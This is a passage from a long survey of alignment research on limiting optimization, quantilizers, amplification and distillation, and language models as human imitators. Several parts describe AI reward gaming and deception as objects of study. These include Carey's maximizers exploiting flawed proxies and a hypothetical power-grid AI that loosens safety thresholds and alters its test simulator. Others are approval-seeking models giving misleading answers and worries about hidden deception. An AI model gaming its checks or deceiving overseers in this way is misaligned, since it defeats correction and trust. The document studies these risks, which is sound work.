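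The 1/q bound still holds in this case but no longer means much, because it counts only the harm and ignores the lost benefits. Carey worked out what happens when the objective can miss both. Let U be the score on the objective and I the part of an action's true value that U leaves out. The demonstrations are good enough that the human's average I is at least −k. The best strategy then depends on how large the missing part can be:

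| What the objective can miss | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|
| Harms of any size, no benefits | Quantilizer | average U − k/q |
| Harms of any size, benefits up to c | Quantilizer | average U − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| Harms up to c, benefits of any size | Imitator or maximizer | human's average U − k, or highest U − c |
| Harms and benefits of any size | Imitator | human's average U − k |

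Suppose k is 1 and q is 0.1. If the objective misses only harms, the guarantee is 10 below the average score. If it can also miss benefits of up to 5, the guarantee drops to 55 below it, because the human's good record may depend on common hidden benefits that offset rare disasters. The quantilizer could lose those benefits and make the disasters ten times as likely.

If there is no limit to how much good or harm an action can do, the quantilizer has no guarantee. This is probably the realistic case for an AI that acts freely in the world, where it could do immense good or harm. A quantilizer is easier to justify for a narrow task in which people rarely do anything with large side effects.

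### Quantilizers that build other agents

People had earlier proposed satisficers, which accept any action that scores above some threshold. A satisficer might reach its threshold by building a maximizer. According to MIRI, a quantilizer can avoid this if the base distribution makes building a maximizer very unlikely.

*Embedded Agency*, by the MIRI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, raises the objection that a quantilizer has no particular reason to build other quantilizers. The random choice is part of how the agent works, not part of its objective, so the objective doesn't favor a successor that works the same way.

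This matters most when the task is to write software. If an agent has to write a trading program, its base distribution is the programs human programmers would write, and many of them would write one that maximizes profit. Suppose 1% of their programs are dangerous maximizers and these score highest. A 0.01-quantilizer would then write one every time without exceeding its bound.

### Carey's experiments

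Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games. In each, the agent trained on a flawed score, or proxy, while Carey measured its performance on the real task:

| Game | Recorded human games | Proxy | Real task | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each moment | Reach the finish line quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | How far the robot leans forward | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
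| Video Pinball | 380 | Score in the game | Score without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

Carey recorded the Mountain Car games personally and the Hopper games with help from a student volunteer. The pinball games came from an existing collection. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the human games by the proxy, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to copy them by behavioral cloning. Carey reported results for q values of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs for each, and compared these agents with a plain imitator, which copied all the games, and a maximizer trained on the proxy by reinforcement learning.

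The maximizer got a high proxy score in all three games but did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers beat it every time. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer was also substantially better than the imitator, but quantilizers with a higher q were hardly better. In the other two games, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong.

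The results also didn't match the theory. Only pinball met the condition for the guarantee, since trapping the ball could only lower the real score, but quantilizers did best in Hopper. Carey noted that the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, while these agents only approximated one from a limited number of games. At q = 0.01, the network had about 38 games to copy in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in pinball. Behavioral cloning is unreliable with so few examples, which may explain some of the poor results.

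### Quantilizing a language model

A language model trained on human writing can supply the base distribution for Taylor's theory. Jermyn considered prompting the model with a description of the writer as a good person who wants to do a certain task, then having it write that person's plan. The system would sample many plans and return the best.

A single sample would be about as safe and as useful as a random good person. Taking the best of many samples makes the system more capable, but Jermyn thought it also reduces safety. For a biology problem, the best plan might come from an imagined biologist on the best day of their life, or from one more capable than anybody alive. It might even come from the model imitating a deceptive AI that pretends to be a biologist. The 1/q bound still holds relative to the model, but the model isn't the trustworthy human the designers wanted to copy.

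Taylor had suggested that a quantilizer could avoid part of this tradeoff by having a large effect in one chosen area and little effect elsewhere. Jermyn couldn't see how this helped, since it seemed to lead to the same algorithm. A commenter replied that quantilizers were never meant to make language models safer, only to be safer than systems that don't imitate humans at all. The commenter thought unsafe training data was a bigger problem than the choice of q.

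### Limited optimization in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still looking for ways to limit optimization. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to how a language model generates answers and limits the KL divergence from a reference model.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) cites Taylor's paper among earlier work on limiting optimization. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe if it maximizes almost any fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. To prevent this, the designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want.

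In one example, an AI maintains the software for a power grid, and its objective rewards fewer outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It also alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An AI that acted at random would be much safer, because it probably couldn't write a change that anyone would accept.

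They also prove what they call "Goldilocks' Law", which says that a limited amount of optimization can be better than none. Their agent chooses a distribution P over policies to maximize

λ × (expected score on the objective) − KL(P, P₀)

where a higher λ allows more optimization. Even if the designers can supply only a little information about what they want, some objective and some value of λ will do better than the baseline P₀, under mild conditions. The theorem doesn't tell them how to find that λ.

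This approach differs from a quantilizer in two important ways. First, P₀ contains the best policies that an agent could choose without knowing anything about its surroundings or the designers' wishes, so it isn't a model of a human. Second, a bound on KL divergence limits how far the agent departs from its baseline on average, while a quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become. A 0.1-quantilizer can make a one-in-a-million action at most ten times as likely, but an agent with the same KL divergence from the baseline, about 2.3, could take that action 20% of the time.

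## Going beyond one person's ability: amplification and distillation

A quantilizer chooses from the best of a person's ideas, so it still leaves out everything the person would never think of. To address this, Christiano proposed in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that the people being copied use AI. That AI has to be safe too, so he suggested using an earlier imitation of the same people.

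His scheme alternates between two steps. Amplification makes a person more capable by letting them consult copies of an AI system. Distillation trains a faster model to reproduce what the amplified person does. The new model then helps the person in the next round.

### Humans consulting HCH

In January 2016, in *Humans consulting HCH*, Christiano imagined giving a person named Hugh a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this arrangement HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", after Yudkowsky suggested using a recursive acronym.

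A puzzle shows how the copies can help. Each of 64 lockers contains a card with a locker number on it, and no two cards have the same number. Hugh starts at locker 5, reads the card, goes to the locker it names, and repeats. He wants to know where he will be after 40 steps, but has time to open only three lockers.

Hugh can ask one copy of himself where the first 20 steps lead, then ask another where 20 more steps lead from there. Each of those copies splits 20 steps into 10 and 10, and the copies they consult split 10 into 5 and 5. A copy with five steps asks two others to cover two steps each and opens one locker himself. Altogether, 31 Hughs open 40 lockers, and none opens more than two.

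Christiano thought HCH was his best precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems. His 2012 definition served a similar purpose, but it imagined one person thinking for an immense time. In HCH, each copy can think for only an hour or a day, which is much closer to the conditions in which people have observed the real Hugh.

Nobody can build an infinite tree of Hughs, but a commenter on the essay described approaching it one level at a time. The lowest level is a prediction of what Hugh would say on his own, and each later level learns from the one below. HCH is the limit of this series, which would take infinitely many rounds of training to reach.

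### One question, five rounds

Christiano's first full proposal for training such a system was ALBA, also from 2016. A person, B₀, trains an agent, A₁, by rewarding it. Copies of A₁ working together make a more capable overseer, B₁, which trains A₂, and so on. By 2018 the general scheme was known as iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA. Each round has two steps:

1. **Amplify.** Hugh answers questions with the help of several copies of the current model.
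2. **Distill.** The designers train a new model to give the same answers directly, without Hugh.

In the locker puzzle, each round roughly doubles the number of steps that Hugh can cover:

| Round | Hugh's help | Longest chain he can follow | How he works toward 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 3 steps | Opens 2 lockers |
| 2 | Model 1 | 7 steps | Covers 5 as 2 + 2 + 1 |
| 3 | Model 2 | 15 steps | Covers 10 as 5 + 5 |
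| 4 | Model 3 | 31 steps | Covers 20 as 10 + 10 |
| 5 | Model 4 | 63 steps | Covers 40 as 20 + 20 |

Model 5 learns from Hugh's answers in round 5, so it can answer the 40-step question on its own. Hugh splits a question at most once per round, because the model can already answer the smaller questions. If every model were a perfect copy, Model 5 would give the same answer as the tree of 31 Hughs.

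Small copying errors can build up here, much as they do in behavioral cloning. Suppose Hugh never makes a mistake, but each distillation gives the new model an extra 0.1% chance of answering wrongly. Hugh needs two correct answers from the previous model each time, so the error rate slightly more than doubles with every round. It is about 3% after five rounds, and after ten the model is wrong more often than it is right. To prevent this, Hugh would need a way to check the answers, or the designers would need to keep correcting the earlier models.

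Christiano compared the method to AlphaGo Zero, a later version of the Go program AlphaGo. According to *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, the program chooses each move with a search of 1,600 steps, guided by a network that suggests promising moves. It then trains the network to predict the move that the search will choose. Better suggestions make the search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

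But the rules of Go determine who wins, so AlphaGo Zero has an outside measure of success. Iterated amplification is meant for tasks that have no such measure. OpenAI, the AI company where Christiano then worked, pointed out this difference when it announced its experiments with the method.

One example is comparing two designs for a city's transit system. An AI could copy an expert's opinion, but the expert may be wrong, and it could take ten years to find out how well a design works. Hugh could instead ask copies of the model about each design's usefulness, cost and risks. To estimate construction costs, a copy could look for similar projects and work out how this one differs. Hugh would still have to decide how much extra delay to accept for a lower fare, and the model would learn these value judgments along with the facts.

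In a critique also titled *ALBA*, Armstrong doubted that an agent could stay "aligned" while its abilities grew. He imagined a reward that perfectly matches human happiness in ordinary circumstances and in the few unusual ones that people can think of. An agent that can only act in ordinary circumstances is safe with this reward, but a more capable agent could create new circumstances in which the reward favors something terrible. Armstrong thought the proposal was good in practice, but he thought it made no sense to call an agent aligned without saying how capable it was.

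### Two ways to distill

The designers can train the new model to copy the amplified person or to earn their approval. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, called the first method imitative amplification. If M is the model and Amp(M) is a person answering questions with its help, the two training goals are:

Imitative amplification: make M's answer as close as possible to Amp(M)'s answer

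Approval-based amplification: make Amp(M)'s rating of M's answer as high as possible

Imitative amplification leads to HCH if it is repeated forever with perfect training. Hubinger considered this an advantage because HCH consists entirely of people, whom the designers can choose and instruct. These people could still make bad decisions together, but nobody would have to work out the aims of an unfamiliar optimizer inside HCH.

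Approval-based amplification produces a tree in which people alternate with models trained to earn high ratings from them. Each model is an approval-directed agent, so it has the same incentive to find answers that look better than they are. A misleading answer can also affect every later round, because the person uses it when training the next model.

Like other approval-directed agents, these models can use good ideas that Hugh would recognize but wouldn't have had himself. They may also seem to work better at first than they do, if it takes years to discover that some of their ideas are bad.

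Hubinger noted that another rating rule removes this difference. Hugh could write down his own answer before seeing the model's, then rate the model's answer by how close it is to his. This would lead back to HCH, though it would also give up the good ideas that Hugh could recognize but not think of himself. In an earlier post, Hubinger doubted that this rule would work reliably, since Hugh would still see the model's answer and might let it influence his rating.

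Christiano and Ought, a nonprofit that studied how people can break questions into parts, moved toward the approval version. Christiano reportedly worried about what happens when the amplified person becomes too capable for the model to copy. As in the block-stacking example, the model's closest imitation may then be a useless answer. If Hugh rates the answers instead, the model can look for the best one within its abilities.

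### The experiment of 2018

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested the imitation version on five small computing problems. A fixed program took the place of the human. It knew how to split each problem into easier questions and combine the answers, but couldn't efficiently solve the whole problem that way. One of the problems is the locker puzzle in mathematical form:

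| Task | What the model has to find | Queries to the splitting program |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where a chain of up to 63 steps leads | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | The value of a variable defined by other variables | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label of the group that a point belongs to | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of one-way links | 24,000 |
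| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | 10,000 |

Training involved four processes running at once:

1. The program answered sample questions by splitting them and sending the parts to the current model, while the researchers recorded every decision it made.
2. A second model learned from these records to imitate the program.
3. The imitation of the program then answered many more questions with the main model's help.
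4. The main model learned to predict those answers directly.

At first the main model answered at random, but the program could solve the easiest questions without it. Once the model had learned those, the program could use it to answer slightly harder ones. The problems got harder whenever the model reached 85% accuracy, growing from size 8 to size 64.

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues used ordinary supervised learning to train models on the correct answers to whole problems. Amplification solved all five tasks with at most a modest increase in training steps, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 queries to the splitting program. If a person had to supply this information, training might be affordable only with amplification.

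The errors also stayed small. The model was always slightly less accurate than the amplified system it learned from, and at each level of question that system was slightly less accurate than the model was on the level below. Some of the splitting rules included checks. In the shortest-path task, for example, the program tested whether a suggested next point was connected to the current one, and gave no answer if it wasn't.

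The experiment shows that a model can learn from a teacher that depends on the model's own answers, a process that could easily have been unstable. It is much weaker evidence about amplifying a person, because the program always split questions correctly and received the right answer whenever it looked up a basic fact, such as the card in one locker. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their results didn't show whether people can break up real problems in a useful way.

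They also pointed out that the trained model may solve a problem quite differently from the program it was trained to imitate. This can make the model more efficient, because many problems are easier to solve as a whole than in pieces. But it also weakens the safety argument, because Hugh can inspect each small step in the tree, while the final model may take none of those steps and only happen to give the same answers on the training questions.

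### Can an inexact copy be safe?

Yudkowsky had followed the proposal closely. Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, published a long list of objections with Christiano's replies.

He thought imitation was the most promising part. To explain why, he described a program that solves Rubik's Cubes but also uses the computer's memory to send cellphone signals. Tests can show that it solves the cube, but showing that it does nothing else is much harder. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person wouldn't have this problem, because it would contain only what the person would have put there.

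Yudkowsky objected that imitating a person exactly is harder than outperforming them. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper, and playing Go exactly like a particular master is harder than beating him. An AI that could copy a person exactly would therefore probably be smarter than any person. Designers would need a safe superintelligence before they could start amplification and distillation, which was supposed to produce one.

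An inexact copy might be easier to build, but its safety depends on what kind of mistakes it makes. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with a copy of Christiano whose only difference was an IQ five points lower. But if designers know only that people can't tell the copy from a human, it could do any harm that people can't detect.

Christiano agreed that exact imitation was unrealistic and said his plan didn't depend on it. He wanted a stronger overseer to look inside the model for signs that it was optimizing for something harmful, and other methods to find situations in which it would behave badly. He hoped these safeguards would let the copies make plenty of ordinary mistakes without becoming dangerous, but wrote that if either proved impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

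They also discussed Christiano's older idea of training a million different predictors and discarding those whose predictions of people proved wrong. Yudkowsky estimated that catching the dishonest ones could take 14 million samples, each requiring somebody to think for a day, or about 38,000 years of human thought in total. Christiano believed far fewer samples would do, but he had already become pessimistic about the idea. He thought even a method that made AI ten times slower would almost certainly fail, because developers with less careful methods would be so far ahead.

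### Can many short thoughts make a safe long one?

Yudkowsky's other main objection would apply even if the copies were perfect. It draws on the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", in which an English speaker follows written rules for arranging Chinese characters. The room can hold a conversation in Chinese although the person inside doesn't understand the language. Yudkowsky added that if the room ordered dinner, the person's taste in food would have no effect on the order.

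Yudkowsky worried that people in a large tree would be in the same position. In his example, each person lives for one day, starts out knowing arithmetic, and can learn some algebra in that time. Together they have to invent Hessian-free optimization, an advanced method of training neural networks. He thought they would probably fail unless they mechanically carried out the steps of some larger intelligence that none of them understood. Their good intentions would then be useless, because nobody could tell whether the result would be used for good or evil.

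Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming that a system made of safe parts must be safe. He thought AI systems go wrong because something in them is optimizing for the wrong result. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them without introducing it, and repeat. He listed ways harmful optimization could get in: people might deliberately search for powerful answers, ideas might spread through the tree because they are good at spreading, or somebody might start pursuing a harmful goal in an unusual situation. He described avoiding all this as a goal he was still struggling with.

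In the comments, Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists, working one after another for a week each, could match one scientist working for a year. The commenter he was debating thought they probably could, but doubted that a trillion scientists with ten minutes each could do as well, because none would have time to learn what the others had found. In the commenter's view, they would become "human transistors", storing and moving pieces of a theory that nobody understood.

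Christiano thought people could divide up a theory too. If a theory is defined by two conditions, one person can work with the first and another with the second. Flashes of insight are harder to divide. The tree can replace them by generating an enormous number of ideas and checking each one. But such a search may also find an idea that fools the people checking it, which is the danger imitation was supposed to avoid.

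Some skills can't be divided. A scientist who has spent years learning to recognize a pattern may be unable to explain how they do it, so other people can't reproduce the skill by asking small questions. Christiano answered that the tree only needs to be able to learn the skill again from the same evidence, not recover it from the scientist's brain.

Wei Dai pointed out that Christiano's later proposals narrowed what an AI had to imitate from everything a person does to a small part of it, which the AI could perhaps learn exactly. In the locker puzzle, a model could learn how Hugh splits a chain in half without learning his memories or plans. Some versions of the scheme gave each person less than 100 bits at a time, about as much as a dozen typed characters. Such short messages might also stop a manipulative argument from spreading through the tree.

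This makes the objection about inexact copies less serious but strengthens the objection about understanding. A model can copy a person's response to a dozen characters much more easily than it can copy a day of scientific work, but a person who sees only a dozen characters has almost no chance of noticing that the whole tree is doing harm. Wei Dai also noted that the problem of inexact copying returns when a new model learns to reproduce the whole tree's answers. The designers would still need an overseer that can look inside that model.

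### What became of the approach

Christiano expected that within one or two years there would be good demonstrations of people splitting difficult problems, such as inventing Hessian-free optimization, into tiny pieces without merely acting like transistors in a computer. Two years later, he told a reader that the demonstrations hadn't appeared. He was happy with the progress on somewhat easier questions, including some in physics, but it had been much slower than he had hoped.

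Other researchers had planned experiments closer to real tasks. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) proposed three projects in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. One would test whether learning to split high-school mathematics problems into parts works better than ordinary supervised learning, and another would train neural networks on the internal steps of computer programs.

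Hubinger added regular inspections to imitative amplification. Whenever the designers replace the model the person consults, the amplified person examines the model in training for deception or other dangerous behavior. The inspector is always at least as capable as the system the model is learning to copy. Inspection could still fail, because the model can become more capable than its inspector if it finds a more efficient way to do the same work, or because deception may be easier to hide than to find.

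By 2021, when Filan interviewed him for a podcast, Christiano had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models and moved to the Alignment Research Center, a research organization. Repeating amplification and distillation until a model far exceeds the people who trained it was still a proposal.

Research from 2025 and 2026 is especially relevant to the approval version. An amplified Hugh would rely on copies of the model when rating its answers, so the model could learn to influence him through those copies. An agent in the MONA loan experiment similarly learned to influence a frozen copy of the model. Hugh's assistants could catch many mistakes that he would miss. But because each learned from an earlier version of Hugh, they may share his blind spots, and training would then fail to remove the hard-to-notice mistakes that *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warned about.

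## Language model pretraining as large-scale human imitation, 2019 to 2023

Under amplification, somebody would deliberately train an imitator of a particular person. Developers were already training imitators of people in general. In February 2016, Christiano wrote that imitation was a dominant way to train machine learning systems. Object recognition systems copy the people who labeled their pictures, translation systems copy human translators, and transcription systems copy human transcribers. The main exceptions were game-playing programs and other reinforcement learning systems, which are trained to maximize an externally defined score. Only a small minority of researchers described their work as imitation, which made the goal look rarer than it was.

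Language models, which Christiano didn't mention, soon became the largest example of human imitation. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict human-written text. This eventually gave alignment researchers a far more capable imitator than any they had in 2015, but they hadn't chosen the people it imitated.

### Why predicting the next word is imitation

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the terms of behavioral cloning, the text so far is the situation and the next token is the action. Training adjusts the model M to lower its loss:

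loss = − average over the training text of ln M(token, given the text before it)

Consider all the places where people have written some text c, and let H(t) be the fraction of them in which the next token is t. Let M(t) be the model's probability for t after the same text. The average loss at c is

− sum over t of H(t) × ln M(t) = entropy of H + KL(H, M)

As in behavioral cloning, the model can't change the entropy, so training can lower the loss only by lowering the KL divergence. For any positive number x, ln x is at most x − 1, so

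− KL(H, M) = sum of H(t) × ln( M(t) / H(t) ) ≤ sum of ( M(t) − H(t) ) ≤ 0

The two sides are equal only when M(t) = H(t) for every token, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the people who wrote the text.

Suppose 60% of writers continue "If you break a mirror, you will have" with "seven", for seven years of bad luck, and 40% continue with "to", as in "to sweep it up". A model that gives the two words these same probabilities has an average loss of 0.67. A more sensible model that gives "seven" 10% and "to" 90% has a loss of 1.42, so training would raise its probability of repeating the superstition back toward 60%.

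To generate text, the system picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a perfect model would produce each document as often as people do. Real models have the usual weaknesses of behavioral cloning. The loss only weakly penalizes giving some probability to tokens that people are unlikely to write, and once a model makes a mistake, it has to continue from text that a person might never have written.

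### Reactions to GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, which the company had trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs and do basic translation, summarization and question answering without specific training for these tasks.

Gurkenglas (2019), in *Implications of GPT-2*, suggested that if a later model could hold one side of a conversation well enough to pass for a person, it could play an alignment researcher. Running a model takes much less computation than training it, so many copies could consult each other as in HCH, without Christiano's repeated rounds of training. Gurkenglas called this "a source of superintelligence that doesn't automatically run into utility maximizers".

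A commenter objected that GPT-2 also optimizes something, since training minimizes its loss. Gurkenglas replied that training adjusts the network's weights to improve a score, whereas a utility maximizer chooses actions by predicting their effects on the world. The commenter then imagined a very capable model giving a harmful answer that causes people to run it many more times on text it can predict perfectly. But during pretraining, a model's predictions don't affect which text it sees next, so making strange predictions to get easier text later would only make it less accurate.

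This is an important difference from Christiano's game in which Arthur tries to fool Eva, because Arthur could gain by tampering with the judge. But the reply covers only what training rewards, and the network might compute something else. The commenter came to think the worry was about an optimizer arising inside the model, which is a separate dispute.

The same commenter doubted that GPT-2 could sort a list of four numbers. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a much larger model that could do some arithmetic without special training. It could also often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives the model to continue.

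Alignment writers noticed that designers now had to find an opening that people would probably follow with the desired text, rather than write down an objective. This is fairly easy for addition, because a list of solved sums usually continues with another solved sum. It is harder if the user wants a working design for a cheap fusion generator. Most documents that claim to contain one are by cranks or novelists, so an accurate imitation would be useless even if the model had learned enough physics to do better.

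### Imitating people's mistakes

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) measured a related problem. They distinguished two reasons a language model might give a false answer. The model may not have learned its training text well enough, as when GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (the correct product is 152,643). Or the false answer may be likely in the training text, so the loss rewards the model for giving it. They called answers of the second kind "imitative falsehoods".

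A better predictor should make fewer mistakes of the first kind but more of the second. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 models of four sizes what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest gave a true but unhelpful description of mirrors, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

Their test had 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. They counted an answer as truthful if it avoided asserting anything false, so "No comment" passed. They therefore also recorded whether each answer was informative:

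| | Best model (GPT-3, told to be helpful) | One person with internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 58% | 94% |
| Truthful and informative | 21% | 87% |
| False and informative | 42% | 6% |

Larger models generally did worse. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

Lin and colleagues deliberately wrote questions that some people get wrong and dropped those that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so the scores don't show how often these models were wrong in ordinary use. The models might also have failed for reasons other than imitation, such as odd wording. To check this, the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into plain trivia, and larger models did *better* on these versions. Rewording the original questions without changing their meaning made little difference. Only GPT-3 was used to select questions,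 but other model families showed the same pattern. These results suggest that many of the false answers came from imitation.

These results describe the models of 2021, but they exposed a gap in the safety argument. Christiano's copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do", which is reassuring if you are careful and honest, but a model trained on internet text imitates internet writers, including when they repeat falsehoods. Lin and colleagues concluded that training models to do something other than imitate was a more promising way to improve truthfulness than making them larger.

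### Choosing whom to imitate

The proposals of 2015 assumed that designers would choose a trustworthy person and record what that person did. A pretrained model instead learns from a huge number of writers, and the text before each token gives it evidence about who is writing. Its ideal prediction is a weighted average:

H(t) = sum over writers of P(writer, given the text so far) × P(t, given that writer and the text so far)

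Suppose the training text comes equally from superstitious writers and science writers. Asked about a broken mirror, the superstitious writers mention bad luck 80% of the time and the science writers 10%. If the model sees only the question, it should mention bad luck 45% of the time. If the question follows a paragraph that a science writer is nine times as likely as a superstitious one to have written, the model should give the science writers 90% of the weight, and the chance of bad luck being mentioned falls to 17%. More evidence of this kind could bring it close to 10%, the science writers' own rate, but no lower.

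A prompt can lead a language model to imitate a more reliable writer, but it can't guarantee one. Jermyn gave two examples in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. If the prompt asks for a plan by a good person, the model may imitate someone who only thinks they are good, since such a person could also have written the prompt. Asking for a plan by an extremely capable person may produce a better plan, but it also increases the risk. The model might imitate a biologist whose beneficial invention happens to make it easier to engineer a pandemic.

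In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far prompting could go toward making a language model act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They placed 14 invented conversations with such an assistant, about 4,600 words in all, before the user's message. Two of the researchers had written these conversations without much planning. None showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behavior, probably because a person who talks like this assistant usually wouldn't help with a crime.

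They found that a few examples could work better in the prompt than as further training data. Examples in a prompt show the model what sort of document it is continuing, while further training on them can also teach it that text in general looks like them. The researchers could then train a new model to match the prompted model's probabilities, so that it behaved similarly without the prompt.

Askell and colleagues still expected prompting to have serious limits. It might only teach a model to imitate some blend of its training text, and never to do better than the people who wrote it. It could also make a model seem honest when it isn't. An honest person's writing might imply that they can book a flight, but the same text would be false coming from a model that can't, so a model sometimes has to write things no human would in order to be honest about itself.

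They also compared imitation with training a model to tell better answers from worse ones, which shows it what to avoid as well as what to do. This training worked much better than imitation when answers could range from poor to excellent, as summaries do, and about as well when answers were simply right or wrong.

### The model and its characters

If a prompt selects a writer, it makes sense to distinguish the model from whoever it is imitating. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written at Anthropic, credits this idea to several earlier writers, including Andreas and the pseudonymous janus in 2022, and Hubinger and colleagues in 2023. The paper illustrates it with a story that a pretrained version of Claude completed. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. In the model's continuation, David secretly wants the same job, so he gives her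 a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to keep track of what each character wants and what Linda doesn't know.

David schemes to get the job, but the model has no stake in whether he succeeds. It could just as easily write a continuation in which Linda finds out and gets the job. On this view, often called the simulator view, any goals belong to the characters, and the model is a bit like the laws of physics, which govern everything people do without sharing their goals.

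Viewing a language model as a predictor that can imitate many characters changed the safety argument in two ways. First, it offered an alternative to treating every capable AI as a maximizer with one fixed objective, since a good predictor can imitate people with opposite aims, or people who pursue their aims badly. Second, it made clear that a safe predictor can still imitate a dangerous character. A model predicts con artists' writing better if it can imitate them, so training rewards it for learning to. Designers therefore have to control which characters the model imitates, and for how long.

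### Why predicting text can be harder than writing it

The simulator view leaves open how intelligent the predictor will become. Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that the training task doesn't limit a model to human-level capability, even though people wrote the training text.

Yudkowsky argued that a lot of text is harder to predict than to write. His first example was an online list in which each line gives the product of two primes, then the primes themselves. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a model has to factor the product to predict the primes. Retrodiction has the same problem because it also scores the probability of a person's real answer. Scientists learn the results they report by running an experiment, whereas a model has to predict those results from the earlier text of the paper. People may also spend days on a paragraph that the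 model has to predict one word at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each word.

He similarly argued that a person can make a typing mistake without special knowledge, but a model may have to understand that person very well to predict which mistake they will make. The model could then reproduce the person's mistakes without being as error-prone itself.

Yudkowsky further concluded that it would be surprising if a model solved the prediction task by thinking as humans do, because the task differs from being human and is harder. Commenters objected to this inference more than to the examples. One argued that being human has no fixed limit either, since more intelligent people are better at it. Another defended the comparison and added that practically any task, including chess and calculating digits of pi, is harder in this sense, because it leaves room to do better than people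 do. According to one reviewer, Yudkowsky defended only the narrower claim in the comments that human ability isn't enough to do the prediction task perfectly.

The narrower claim is correct, and it removes one reason for expecting imitators to stop at human level. It doesn't show how far real training will go, because a model may never learn to factor large numbers even if doing so would lower its loss. It also doesn't show how the model thinks. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a related objection to calling AI systems mere next-token predictors. It argues that, at the level where that description is true, people are also just predictors of their next sensory input.

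If Yudkowsky is right about how models think, the safety claim is weaker for pretrained models than it was for whole brain emulation. An emulation is supposed to behave like the person because it works like the person. A pretrained model could produce the same sentences by a quite different process, so its resemblance to the person in ordinary text would be weaker evidence about what it will do in unusual situations.

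### Outplaying the players it copied

A chess experiment shows one way an imitator can surpass the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three small language models on text records of games from the online server Lichess. The models were trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. The training data included the moves and result of each game but no ratings, rules or pictures of the board. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

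The 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of about 1500, but only when the researchers made them choose their most probable moves. The 1500 model did no better than the players it had copied.

The deciding factor was the temperature, which controls how the system picks from the model's probabilities. At temperature 1, it picks each option with exactly the probability the model assigns. Lower temperatures favor the most likely options, and near zero the system picks the most likely one almost every time. Zhang and colleagues proved that in a simple case, where each training example is equally likely to come from any of the experts, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 can't beat the best expert. Its probabilities are the average of the experts' probabilities, so its average score is the average of their scores.

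At a low temperature, the system in effect takes a vote. Suppose there are three players and four legal moves in every position. Each player knows the best move in a different third of all positions and guesses at random in the rest. Each therefore finds the best move half the time. In any position, one player is certain of the best move and the other two each choose it 25% of the time, so the model gives it 50% and each bad move about 17%:

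| Temperature | Chance of the best move | Chance of each bad move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 8% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The model needs no measure of good play for this. The players' mistakes are scattered over different moves, while their good moves agree.

In real games, most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 in some. One would expect this if weak players play reasonably until they make a serious blunder, and different players blunder differently. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the 1500 model failed to improve because stronger players' moves are less varied. In common positions, they found that variety fell as the rating limit rose.

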